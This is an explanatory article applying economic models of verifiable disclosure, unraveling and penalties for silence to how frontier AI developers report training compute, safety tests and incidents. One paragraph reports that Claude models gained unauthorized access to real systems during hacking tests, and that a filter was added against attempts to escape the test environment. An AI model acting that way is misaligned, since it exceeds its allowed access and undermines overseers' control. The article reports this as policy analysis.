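# Verifiable disclosure, unraveling and penalties for non-disclosure in AI developers' reporting

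## What AI developers know, and what it means to disclose it verifiably

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models know things about them that outsiders cannot see directly, such as how much computing went into training, which dangers the company tested for and what the tests found. Verifiable disclosure means releasing such a fact in a form that the recipient can check, so the company can still withhold the fact but cannot fake it. Economists have studied this kind of disclosure, mostly by sellers of goods and shares, since around 1980. Their best-known result is that withholding information tends not to help sellers, because buyers assume that whatever is withheld is unfavorable.

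In AI, the frontier developers hold most of the relevant information. These are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others that train the most capable general-purpose models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, concluded that these companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what risks they carry.

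### What a developer knows

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for risk because a number is easy to write into a rule. Under a compute threshold, developers have heavier duties for any model whose training took more than a set amount. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set one of 10²⁶. A developer can tell from its own records whether a model exceeds the threshold, but a regulator mostly has to rely on the developer for that information.

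Outsiders know little more about the training data. A developer may have collected it from the web, licensed it or paid people to produce it. Outsiders would want to know whether the owners consented, whether the data includes illegal images, and whether someone planted material to corrupt the model.

Safety tests bear most directly on harm. Developers check whether a model can help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon, whether it deceives people, and how well its safeguards hold when testers attack them (red-teaming). A score means little without details of how the test was run. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers report the size and skills of the team that tested for biological risk, and any extra training the testers gave the model to bring out its abilities. For tests by outsiders,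 Bommasani and colleagues ask how long the testers had access to the model, whether the developer paid them, and what it let them publish. The developer also knows which tests it didn't run and which it ran but didn't report.

Developers also know about incidents, including near misses that hurt nobody and that outsiders would not notice. According to The Signal, a newsletter, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three cases during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic later described its changes, including a filter that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, and said which kinds of training it had paused.

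Models that a developer uses only internally, or shares with a few partners, are harder still to judge because the public cannot try them. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had no plans to release generally because of its hacking ability. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, calls the step unusual. A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

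Developers do not know everything about their own models, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues argue for outside testing. But the economic theory requires only that developers know more than their readers. Economists call the private information that matters to those readers the developer's *type*. In AI, the type might be a model's expected harm, given everything in the developer's files, or the quality of the safety work behind the model. A better type means lower expected harm or better safety work.

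### Who would use the information

Business customers would use test results to choose between models and to guard against weaknesses in the one they build a product on. Investors would factor the risk of an accident or a lawsuit into the share price. Governments buy and regulate AI systems, so they need the facts to make their own purchases, write rules that fit what developers actually do, and decide where to send a small enforcement staff. Information that reaches a government may not reach anyone else. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research center, points to reporting on how little the public can see of how US officials evaluate and approve new models.

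A developer that could see its competitors testing carefully would feel less pressure to rush. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) frames this as the question of whether another developer will follow best practice or cut corners to gain an advantage. But the same developer would also copy any training method it found in a competitor's report, and a criminal would search the report for weak points. A developer's *proprietary cost* is the loss it suffers because rivals or attackers also read what it discloses.

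Bommasani and colleagues prefer open publication in many cases because journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to spot a harm. Kolt and colleagues would let only governments see how a developer built a model, but would share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and other participating developers as well as governments. The two proposals differ mainly over how much of the proprietary cost a developer should have to bear.

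### Talk, signals and proof

A developer that has tested a model thoroughly and found little wrong with it could simply announce that the model is safe. A careless developer could make the same announcement just as easily, so economists call it *cheap talk*. In *Signaling Games*, a survey of the theory, Sobel (2007) explains that readers learn nothing from such talk when every sender wants the same response, because all of them choose whatever wording produces it. Developers are in this position, since each wants to look safe whether or not it is. Cheap talk can be informative when the interests of sender and reader partly coincide, as when an official wants to spend the right amount on a public project and an expert would like to spend a little more.

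Alternatively, the developer could promise to pay for any damage the model does. That promise costs little if the model rarely fails and is ruinous if it fails often, so a developer's willingness to make it is some evidence that the model rarely fails. This is called *signalling*. Sobel gives product warranties as an example. In the original example, from the economist Michael Spence, a worker gets a degree that a less able worker would find harder to earn. Signals can be wasteful. In the standard model, everyone except the least able worker spends more on education than they would if employers could see ability directly.

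Policy writers use the term "costly signal" more loosely. A 2023 CSET brief applied it to any statement or act that would harm the sender if it later backed down, such as a public commitment to test AI models. A safety framework fits this broader definition because it describes what a developer will do, unlike a test result, which describes what the developer has found.

A developer can disclose its test results verifiably by giving the test records and the model to an outside evaluator who reruns the tests. Formally, let *T* be the set of all possible types. A message is a subset *C* of *T*, meaning "my type is in *C*", and a sender of type *t* may send only subsets that contain *t*. Suppose the type is a model's success rate on a hacking test, where lower is safer, and the model succeeds in 30 percent of the tasks. Its developer can prove "exactly 30", disclose only "under 50", or stay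 silent, which amounts to sending the whole of *T*. It cannot send "20", because that subset does not contain 30.

Some facts can be proved in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show by playing well that she is at least that good, but she cannot show that she is no better, because she might have played badly on purpose. Dangerous capabilities are similar. A demonstration can prove that an AI model is able to write a working cyberattack, but it cannot prove that a model is unable to, which is what the developer of a harmless model needs to show. The exact "30" in the example above therefore assumes an evaluator who can tell when a model is performing as well as it can.

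Real communication mostly falls between talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) puts the two on one scale. A sender of type *t* who claims to be type *t′* loses *kC*(*t′*, *t*), where *C* now increases with the size of the lie and *k* scales the loss. At *k* = 0, senders can lie without penalty. As *k* grows without limit, lying disappears and senders can only withhold. Random audits with penalties put a sender between these extremes, where Kartik finds that almost every type exaggerates and readers discount the claims accordingly. Readers discount true claims as well, so an honest sender does badly.

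Some of the evidence in a document may be easier to verify than the rest. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, begins with an investor who sees an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by bankers and a demonstration of new technology in one presentation. System cards are probably similar, and may put a score that outsiders could reproduce next to an assurance that they have to take on trust. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, suggests that an outside reader should be able to trace each step from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguard and the remaining risk. A reader who can trace a claim may still be unable to check it, but one who cannot even trace it has to rely on the company's judgement.

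### Compulsion, checking and the price of silence

Arguments about transparency often conflate three separate questions: whether a developer has to disclose, whether anyone can check what it discloses, and whether it is penalized for staying silent. A law might require companies to describe their safety practices but give the regulator no way to check the descriptions, which would make them close to cheap talk. A company might also voluntarily publish a result that any competent laboratory could reproduce.

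Withholding a report can also put a developer at a disadvantage when reporting is voluntary. In the voluntary version of Kolt and colleagues' scheme, only developers that contribute safety reports receive the reports of others, and members might pay a deposit that they recover over time by taking part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues also propose legal sanctions for false reports, but a developer that reports nothing would escape them unless the law separately required a report.

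Developers that have not disclosed form the *silent pool*, which readers can judge only as a group because they cannot tell its members apart. *Unraveling* is the chain in which the best types disclose, silence then looks worse, the next best disclose, and so on until almost all have disclosed. If the chain stops partway, the type that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent marks the *disclosure threshold*. The chain can stop because of proprietary cost or *certification cost*, which is what a developer spends to produce evidence and have someone check it.

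A regulator can penalize developers that don't disclose. Suppose three non-disclosing developers have models with expected harms of $2 million, $4 million and $9 million a year. Under an *average-based penalty*, each pays according to the group's average, which is $5 million. If the developer at $2 million discloses, the average for the other two rises to $6.5 million, and their penalties rise with it. A *worst-case presumption* treats every non-discloser as the worst possible type from the start, even if no developer that bad exists.

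### Early proposals for AI

By 2020, many AI companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether they kept to them. In response, Brundage and colleagues proposed that year that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. This standard is weaker than the economists', under which a false message is impossible. Their ten recommendations included a task force on how to run and fund third-party audits, more sharing of information about incidents, and a trial in which at least one laboratory would measure in great detail the computing power used for a single project. Their main concern was that even a developer that wanted to make checkable claims might lack the tools. They conceded in a footnote that the tools alone would not be enough, since someone would still have to align developers'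 incentives with the public interest.

Four years later, Kolt and colleagues gave more attention to those incentives. They expected developers to hold back because they feared losing trade secrets, reputation or lawsuits, and feared reporting when competitors did not. Their remedies included removing a developer's name from some reports and shielding participants from liability. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that developers, governments and competitors would all benefit if a developer could credibly show that its systems posed no significant danger to others. This seems right for developers whose systems are safe, but it is less clear what a developer would gain by showing that its systems are dangerous.

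Bommasani and colleagues cited the tobacco industry as a warning, but stressed that they did not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet for years they told the public that the science was unsettled. Lawsuits eventually made the evidence public. Smokers who did not know the research existed had little reason to be suspicious when the companies did not publish it. People who read AI developers' reports at least know that tests exist, even if they do not know which ones. If developers can prove what those tests found, will they do so voluntarily, and if not, what will make them?

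## How silence comes to be read as bad news

In theory they will, if several conditions hold. Economists worked out the argument between 1978 and 1986, starting from the "lemons" problem. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they offer one price for all, based on average quality. In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low, so the cars left on sale are worse.

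In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) considered how good sellers could have their quality certified instead of leaving the market. The best sellers have the most to gain from a certificate, so they get one first. Viscusi, who drew examples from job markets, wrote that the process "unravels from the top down".

Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied takeover bids where the law made bidders state their purpose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended their result to any seller who can prove the quality of his product. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made essentially the same argument about a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer.

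### The chain, round by round

Suppose AI developers' safety quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free.

If every developer stays silent, customers can judge a model only by the average, so they pay $50 for any of them. A developer that scores 80 would get $80 by proving it. Every developer above 50 also gains by disclosing, so they all do. The developers still silent score between 0 and 50, and customers pay $25 for their models. Those between 25 and 50 can get more by disclosing, so they do too, and the price for the remaining silent developers' models falls to $12.50. Each round halves the silent pool. After seven rounds its best member scores less than 1, and the halving can stop only at 0, where a developer gets nothing whether it discloses or not.

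A developer at 20 ends up with $20, although it would have had $50 if everyone had kept quiet. It discloses anyway, because by the third round it would get only $12.50 by staying silent. Developers as a whole earn no more than before, because the average price is still $50 and those above 50 gain exactly what those below 50 lose.

The rounds are steps in a line of reasoning and don't have to take any time. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience of the seller, because they can work out which sellers would stay silent. The argument also applies to a single developer. Grossman was mainly interested in monopolists, since a new product often has only one seller and buyers know little about it. With one developer, the range from 0 to 100 covers the scores customers think it might have, and the reasoning rules out every score it would have disclosed.

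Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller cannot lie about the number. If the label is blank, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Similarly, if the developer in the hacking test described earlier disclosed only "under 50", customers would assume a success rate just short of 50 percent, so the developer does better to prove that the rate is exactly 30 percent.

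### A proof in one step

The result doesn't depend on an even spread of scores or on the rounds. In any silent pool with more than one type, readers value each member at the pool's average, and the best member is worth more than that. That member would gain by leaving, so the pool cannot last. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, give this as the general reason for unraveling: every pool contains some type that would strictly prefer to separate from it.

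Milgrom's proof also covers sellers who disclose part of what they know. Let *θ* be the product's quality, *x* everything the seller knows about it, and *r*(*x*) what he chooses to report. He could have shown the buyer everything, so his report must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality as full disclosure would:

E[*θ* | *x*] ≤ E[*θ* | *r*(*x*)] for every *x*.

Averaged over all values of *x*, both sides equal E[*θ*], the quality the buyer expected before hearing anything. If the right side is never smaller than the left and their averages are equal, they must be equal for every *x*. No seller accepts a price below what his product is worth, and buyers do not overpay on average, so no seller can get more than his product is worth.

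This proof requires buyers to respond to what they hear. Milgrom points out another equilibrium, in the weak sense that neither side could gain by changing its behavior alone. The buyer resolves to ignore every report and buys a fixed amount, so the seller has nothing to gain by speaking and says nothing useful. Milgrom rules this out because a buyer who saw precise evidence of high quality would want to buy more, so his resolution to ignore it is not believable. He therefore requires the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, even an unexpected one. The buyer then adopts "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best reply is to disclose everything.

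### What has to be true

The theorem rests on six premises, each of which would require something specific of a developer's report on its safety tests.

| Premise | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Evidence exists and readers can check it | The developer has run the tests, and an outsider can confirm the results. |
| Disclosure is free | Preparing, checking and publishing the results costs the developer nothing, including any loss to rivals. |
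| Readers know that the developer has the evidence | The developer cannot pass off a result it is withholding as a test it never ran. |
| All readers rank types the same way | Customers, investors and officials agree on which results are better. |
| Readers draw the right inference | Readers notice that a result is missing and ask why a developer with a good one would leave it out. |
| The developer gains from looking better | Better results bring the developer more sales, lighter regulation or something else that it wants. |

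Checkable evidence has to be specific. Grossman gives the example of a doctor, who can prove which medical school he attended and how many malpractice suits he faces, but cannot prove that he is the best ulcer doctor, partly because "best" is too vague to check. "Our model is safe" is also too vague, but a developer can give checkable evidence by reporting a score on a named test with a stated method. The check can come after the sale. A diamond seller can promise a refund if an independent party later finds that the stone weighs less than he said, and buyers treat a seller who refuses to guarantee his statement as if he had said nothing. A developer could similarly accept a penalty if an evaluator failed to reproduce its published scores after release.

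The premise about what readers know is demanding. Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few readers of a safety report could do. Unraveling also assumes that every seller knows the quality of its own goods, as Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values*, and a developer that skipped a test lacks that knowledge. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, reviews later models in which unraveling fails because the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none.

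Grossman assumes that all buyers are identical, and he concedes that his result is harder to extend to buyers who differ. If buyers who would pay more are also more averse to risk than the others, or less, a monopolist might profit by leaving some doubt about quality, because the doubt affects the two groups differently and lets him charge them different prices. Readers of AI safety reports may not even agree on which results are better. A model that refuses most requests to write attack code would look safer to a regulator, but a company that tests its own networks for weaknesses might prefer one that complies. If both read the same report, there is no single best type to disclose first and start the unraveling.

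Even a skeptical reader may not have time to read everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* pieces of data. The seller shows the *k* most favorable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a developer has 40 comparable test results and its customers can absorb only the best 10, they can infer that the other 30 are no better than the tenth best, but not how much worse they are.

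Milgrom and Roberts (1986) show in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that even a single interested party will reveal all the facts if the reader reasons strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the party wants. If the reader lacks these advantages, competition between interested parties is not generally enough to make up for it, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will want to reveal what another hides. Competing AI developers probably meet this condition only in part. Each would like customers to know about a flaw that only its rival's model has, but none has much reason to publicize a flaw that all of their models share.

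The last premise can fail even when readers are perfectly skeptical. Ali and colleagues consider a customer who could prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. The monopolist would then charge her exactly that much, so she would gain nothing by proving it. They find that settings like this one can have equilibria with full, partial or no disclosure, so the theory no longer predicts full disclosure. A developer would be in the customer's position if a regulator used the developer's reports to work out how much more safety work it could afford, and then required all of it.

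### The argument that mandates are redundant

If sellers disclose everything anyway, a law requiring disclosure seems to add nothing. Grossman wrote that when disclosure costs nothing, there is "no role for government intervention to encourage disclosure". He distinguished disclosure laws from laws against fraud, which his argument does not make redundant. Unraveling works only if buyers can trust what sellers do say, whether because the law prohibits fraud or because sellers guarantee their statements.

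Grossman made a parallel argument about warranties, for products whose quality is too costly to prove but whose failures are easy to see. Suppose a product is worth *b*₁ to the buyer if it works and *b*₂ if it fails. A full warranty pays the difference, *b*₁ − *b*₂, when it fails, so the buyer ends up equally well off either way and doesn't need to know how often the product fails. A monopolist offering this warranty can already charge all that the buyer is willing to pay. A monopolist who offers less must expect to earn more that way, and the extra profit would have to leave the buyer worse off than if he bought nothing. A buyer who sees this refuses the offer, so sellers offer full warranties even when no law requires it. His basic version assumes that only the seller affects the chance of failure, but users of an AI model affect it a great deal. The worst AI failures could also cost more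 than any developer is able to pay.

Grossman also thought a disclosure law could do harm. US securities law requires companies that issue shares to disclose every fact that matters to a purchaser. After any bad news, shareholders can claim that the company left something out and demand to search its records. Companies protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount in advance, much of it irrelevant, so readers can no longer find the facts that distinguish good companies from bad ones. A broad duty on AI developers to report everything relevant to safety could have the same effect on system cards.

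But Grossman identified a case in which a broad duty to disclose might help. Buyers who know what they want to find out can ask, and treat a refusal as bad news, but this doesn't work when they have no idea what to ask. A house, for instance, could have so many defects that it is cheaper to make the seller reveal the ones he knows of than to have him vouch for every part of it. A customer can ask an AI developer directly about training compute or a score on a well-known test, but a danger that only the developer's own staff have thought to test for is more like the hidden defect in the house. Grossman warned readers to treat his policy conclusion "with extreme caution" because it fails when disclosure is costly.

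His argument also concerns buyers who bear the consequences of poor quality themselves. But an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon harms people who never bought it. A business customer may not pay extra for a model that is less likely to do this, and then the developer gains no sales by proving that its model is safer. For risks like this, a regulator may be the main reader with a reason to reward good results.

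### When the reader is a regulator

Milgrom suggested that his model could describe a regulated firm and its regulator as well as a salesman and a customer. The same reasoning applies, because a regulator can work out as easily as a customer that a developer with good results would have shown them. But while a customer who distrusts a silent developer can offer less or buy elsewhere, a regulator's suspicion has no effect on the developer unless the regulator has legal authority to act on it.

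Suppose that a regulator rates the same developers from 0 to 100 and inspects those with lower ratings more often. If it may act on what it infers from silence, unraveling proceeds as it did with customers. If the law forbids it to count silence against anyone, it must give every silent developer the average rating of all developers, which is 50. Developers above 50 still disclose, but those below 50 stay silent and receive a higher rating than they deserve. Even if the regulator knows that the silent developers' true average is 25, it cannot act on that knowledge, so unraveling stops after one round. If the regulator instead had to presume that a developer was fully safe until it had evidence to the contrary, it would rate every silent developer 100, and no developer would gain by disclosing.

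The argument that mandates are redundant is much weaker for regulators than for buyers, because a mandate makes a missing report a breach and so gives the regulator grounds to act. A narrower law could leave reporting voluntary but let the regulator inspect developers that don't report more often, or withhold approval until it has seen the results.

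## What stops the chain: costs, missing evidence and rival readers

Even readers who distrust silence and are free to act on that distrust do not always get full disclosure. The chain can stop partway or never start, for reasons economists have modeled since the early 1980s.

### Proof that costs money

Take the developers from the earlier example, with safety quality spread evenly from 0 to 100 and customers who pay $1 for each point they expect. Suppose now that producing the evidence and having someone check it costs each developer $10. A developer with quality *x* is left with *x* − 10 if it discloses. If everyone below *x* stays silent, the silent pool averages *x*/2, and that is what customers pay for its models. The disclosure threshold is the quality at which the two amounts are equal:

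*x* − 10 = *x*/2, so *x* = 20.

Developers below 20 stay silent and get $10 each. One at 15 could prove its quality, but it would have only $5 left after paying for certification. In general, the threshold is twice the certification cost, and at a cost of $50 nobody discloses.

Models of this kind go back to Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model of company managers. Jovanovic worried that sellers disclose too much. In the example, four-fifths of developers spend $10 each on disclosure, which only moves money from worse developers to better ones, because customers pay $50 on average either way. Jovanovic concluded that the government should subsidize sales without disclosure and found no support for making disclosure mandatory. He also warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, in particular that sellers cannot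 misrepresent quality. The example leaves out any harm that readers could prevent by acting on the evidence, and preventing such harm may be the main reason to want evidence about AI.

The cost of disclosure can fall over time. Zhu suggests, in slides on Verrecchia's model, that a falling proprietary cost would lower the threshold, and connects this to delays in companies' accounts. A training method worth hiding at a model's launch may be worth little a year later, once rivals have found it themselves. If the cost dropped from $10 to $4 over that year, developers between 8 and 20 would publish late.

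But a cost does not always stop the chain. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) consider a distribution of quality with a long lower tail, where extremely bad types are rare but not negligible. In their example, the average of everyone below any given point is always at least 1 unit worse than that point. If disclosure costs less than 1 unit, the best member of any silent pool gains by disclosing, so the chain never stops. The harm from AI models may well have such a tail, since a few models could be catastrophic. But a developer cannot lose more than it owns, so it may not bear the full loss that readers fear from the silent pool.

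Cheaper checking would remedy this. If developers shared a standard set of tests, or a public body ran the tests for them, and the cost fell from $10 to $2, the threshold would fall from 20 to 4.

### Evidence that may not exist

Even when disclosure is free, some developers can stay silent if readers are unsure whether a developer has anything to disclose. A developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test. Ronald Dye modeled this effect in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed the model in 1988.

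Let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, and let *q* be the chance that a developer has evidence. Two groups stay silent. The developers without evidence make up a share 1 − *q* of the total and have an average quality of 1/2. The developers that have evidence but fall below the threshold *τ* make up a share *qτ* and average *τ*/2. Because disclosure is free, the developer at the threshold must be worth exactly as much as the average silent developer:

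*τ* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qτ*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qτ*].

This simplifies to (1 − *q*)(1 − 2*τ*) = *qτ*². If half of developers have evidence, the equation becomes *τ*² + 2*τ* − 1 = 0, and *τ* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If 90 percent have it, the equation becomes 9*τ*² + 2*τ* − 1 = 0, and *τ* is about 0.24.

The threshold falls slowly as evidence becomes more common. Even if only one developer in 100 lacked evidence, developers with results below 0.09 could still hide them by staying silent. Readers judge silent developers correctly on average. With *q* at 90 percent, they know that about two-thirds of silent developers are hiding a result, but not which ones. They therefore value the developers that really have no evidence at 0.24, although the true average for those developers is 0.5.

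Readers can safely assume that every large developer has a result for a well-known test that takes an afternoon to run. That assumption is much less safe for an expensive trial of whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon. In the disclosure model, chance determines whether a developer has evidence, but real developers can also decide not to test.

Readers here need proof that the evidence exists, not cheaper checking, because disclosure is already free. For example, an outside body could record each test when it begins, or a rule could require every developer to run the same named tests. The result could stay private at first. Once readers know that a developer has a result, they can again treat its silence as bad news.

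### Costs that only the developer knows

Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as special cases of one model, in which each developer has a disclosure cost that it knows and readers do not. If the cost is the same for everyone, the result is the threshold at 20. If it is zero for some developers and infinite for the rest, the result is Dye's model, since a developer with an infinite cost never discloses, just like one without evidence. In intermediate cases, when a developer does not disclose, readers cannot tell whether its result is weak or its cost is high. They face this problem when a developer withholds its test results "for security reasons", because that explanation could be true or could be a way to hide bad results.

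Full disclosure is an equilibrium in this model if and only if no developer's cost of disclosing exceeds its quality. Readers can punish silence at most by valuing it at zero, so a developer that would end up below zero by disclosing prefers to stay silent. A fixed cost of $10 fails the condition, because a developer with a quality of 5 would lose $5 by disclosing.

But meeting the condition does not guarantee full disclosure. Suppose that disclosure costs each developer 60 percent of what its quality is worth, because rivals copy more from better work. A developer at 5 keeps $2 and one at 100 keeps $40, so if customers value silence at zero, everyone discloses. But universal silence is also an equilibrium, because customers then pay every developer the average of $50, and even the best would keep only $40 by disclosing. If disclosure cost 40 percent instead, the best developer would disclose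 to keep $60, and the others would follow in descending order of quality. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that this is a form of Akerlof's used-car market, in which the owner's loss from keeping the car plays the role of the disclosure cost.

When costs vary between developers, the second equilibrium can be partial, with some developers disclosing and others not. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists alongside full disclosure if costs range up to a developer's entire quality and meet a technical condition on how often they come close to that limit.

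Bertomeu and colleagues adapt a test by the economist Joseph Farrell to decide which equilibrium is more plausible. Customers start by valuing silence at zero, and a developer asks them to read its silence as the average of all the developers who would gain from that reading. In the example with the 60 percent cost, every developer would gain, so the average is $50 and customers have no reason to reject the claim. The test always selects the equilibrium with the least disclosure, so it rejects full disclosure wherever an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists. But the test lets developers propose how their silence is read. A regulator that announced in advance that it would assume the worst, and had the power to keep to this, might hold them to full disclosure.

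Bertomeu and colleagues describe another, unattractive route to full disclosure, in which companies publicly spend money on checks too cheap to prove anything. In the earlier example with a fixed cost of $10, a developer of quality 6 spends $6 on a worthless audit. Customers infer its quality from the amount and pay $6, so the developer is left with nothing. It would have had $10 if it had stayed in the silent pool.

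Private costs also help to explain why companies publish bad news. In simpler models, they never disclose news below the threshold. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted a model with private costs to 19,060 annual observations of whether companies issued US-style earnings forecasts and how earnings turned out. They estimated an average disclosure cost of 1.8 times the standard deviation of earnings surprises, but costs varied so much (with a standard deviation of 4.0) that about a third of companies would have gained from disclosing. These estimates assume that a company's cost is unrelated to its news, and they cannot be determined from the data without that assumption. Still, a developer that publishes one embarrassing result may have faced a low disclosure cost for that result, so readers should not conclude that it has published everything.

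Greater variation in costs also reduces disclosure in the model when costs are low on average or already vary widely. This is a reason to make checking inexpensive for every developer and to make sure readers know that it is, because a silent developer then can't blame high costs.

### Decisions too coarse to reward the truth

Grossman's and Milgrom's buyers could respond to any small improvement in quality, but many real decisions have only a few possible outcomes. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) give the example of a buyer who can take nothing, a product, or a bundle of the product and an add-on. Quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the product alone if she expects quality of at least 1/2, and the bundle if she expects at least 3/4. The seller earns 0.5 on the product alone and 1 on the bundle.

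With full disclosure the seller earns 0.375 on average. In the equilibrium that suits him best he earns half as much again, by grouping qualities as follows:

| True quality | What the buyer learns to expect | What she buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1/8 | Nothing |
| 5/16 to 11/16 | 1/2 | The product alone |
| 1/4 to 5/16, or 11/16 to 1 | 3/4 | The bundle |

A seller with quality 0.3 would sell nothing if the buyer knew the truth, but here he sells the bundle because he sends the same message as the best sellers. The best sellers lose nothing, since the buyer cannot buy more than the bundle. Sellers of middling quality would like to sell the bundle too, but proving a quality of 11/16 or less would not persuade the buyer. Being able to prove quality still limits what a seller can hide. If the product alone earned 0.6, he would like to move some qualities above 3/4 into the middle group,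 but a seller with such a quality would prove it and sell the bundle.

A regulator that can only block a model, restrict it or allow its release is much like this buyer. A developer whose model scores well above the release threshold has no reason to distinguish itself from one whose model would fall below it, and both might report only that their model "met our internal standard". Few real reports would group results as neatly as the table does. Full disclosure is also still an equilibrium, in which the regulator assumes every vague report comes from the worst developer that could have sent it. A regulator that doubts it can keep making that assumption could require exact scores, or make some of its decisions depend more finely on scores, for instance by inspecting more often as scores fall.

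The opposite problem arises when readers can adjust too well. Ali and colleagues, in whose model a customer gained nothing by proving her value to a monopolist, apply the same reasoning to insurance. A lone insurer that learned exactly how risky a client was could set terms that left her no better off than without cover. They prove that voluntary disclosure can then lead, at least approximately, to any outcome the client could have reached by committing to a disclosure policy in advance. It can also leave her worse off than if she could disclose nothing. An AI developer that needed liability cover from a single insurer might withhold its incident records to keep the insurer from setting such terms. Limiting how the insurer may use the records would address this directly. Since 2008, US law has barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that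 people would otherwise feel compelled to disclose them.

### Competitors, attackers and customers who disagree

A proprietary cost works like any other cost in the first model, but it depends on who reads the evidence. Suppose checking a developer's safety file costs $4 and publishing it costs another $26 in business lost to rivals who copy it. The total is $30, so the threshold is 60 and most developers stay silent. If an evaluator reads the file in confidence and publishes only the score, the cost falls to $4 and the threshold to 8. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, explained why managers disclose selectively by distinguishing information that carries this kind of cost from information that does not.

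Disclosing confidentially to an evaluator is the natural way to keep information from rivals, and it also helps against attackers. A criminal could learn much more from a list of the requests that got past a model's safeguards than from a published score. But customers then have to trust the evaluator, and outside researchers lose the chance to catch what it misses.

Price competition can weaken disclosure in another way, as the economist Simon Board argued in 2009. Suppose that all customers prefer safer models but differ in how much they will pay for safety, and that they know one developer scores 100. In a standard model of price competition with no running costs, a rival that customers believe to score *q* earns a profit proportional to

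*q*(100 − *q*)/(400 − *q*)².

A rival's profit peaks when customers think its safety score is about 57, then falls at higher scores because two models that look almost equally safe have to compete on price. A rival that scores 90 would earn more than twice as much if customers thought it scored 50. A developer with one of the safest models therefore prefers not to disclose its score, so the chain of disclosure cannot start at the top. The effect depends on close price competition, so it is probably weak among frontier developers that compete mainly on what their models can do.

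Customers who disagree about what is good can stop the chain even when there is only one seller. Suppose that half of a developer's customers would pay $80 for a model that refuses to write attack code and $20 for one that complies, and that the other half would pay the reverse. If customers think both kinds are equally likely, they will all pay $50. A developer that proves which kind it has can sell to half of them at $80, an average of $40 across all customers, or to all of them at $20. Both kinds of developer therefore earn more by staying silent, and customers have no reason to read the silence as bad news. Half of them end up paying $50 for a model worth $20 to them. De Meza (1984), in *Private disclosure*, found that a truthful monopolist with identical customers never withholds socially valuable information if disclosure is free, but may reveal too little when customers' preferences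 differ in this way. Less expensive verification or a confidential evaluator would not change the developer's incentive, so customers would have to get the fact from someone else or through a mandate.

### Warnings that look like tactics

In all of these models the developer wants to look good, but a developer that discovers an imminent danger and wants its rivals to slow down with it has to make them believe bad news. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

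A rival may suspect that such a warning is a tactic. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing developers, each with a private early warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, both developers set too high a threshold of risk for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, and even a compelling warning then fails to bring joint action. The paper also finds that a developer can undermine trust in the evidence it shares by picking out the most alarming evidence to make its warning look more severe.

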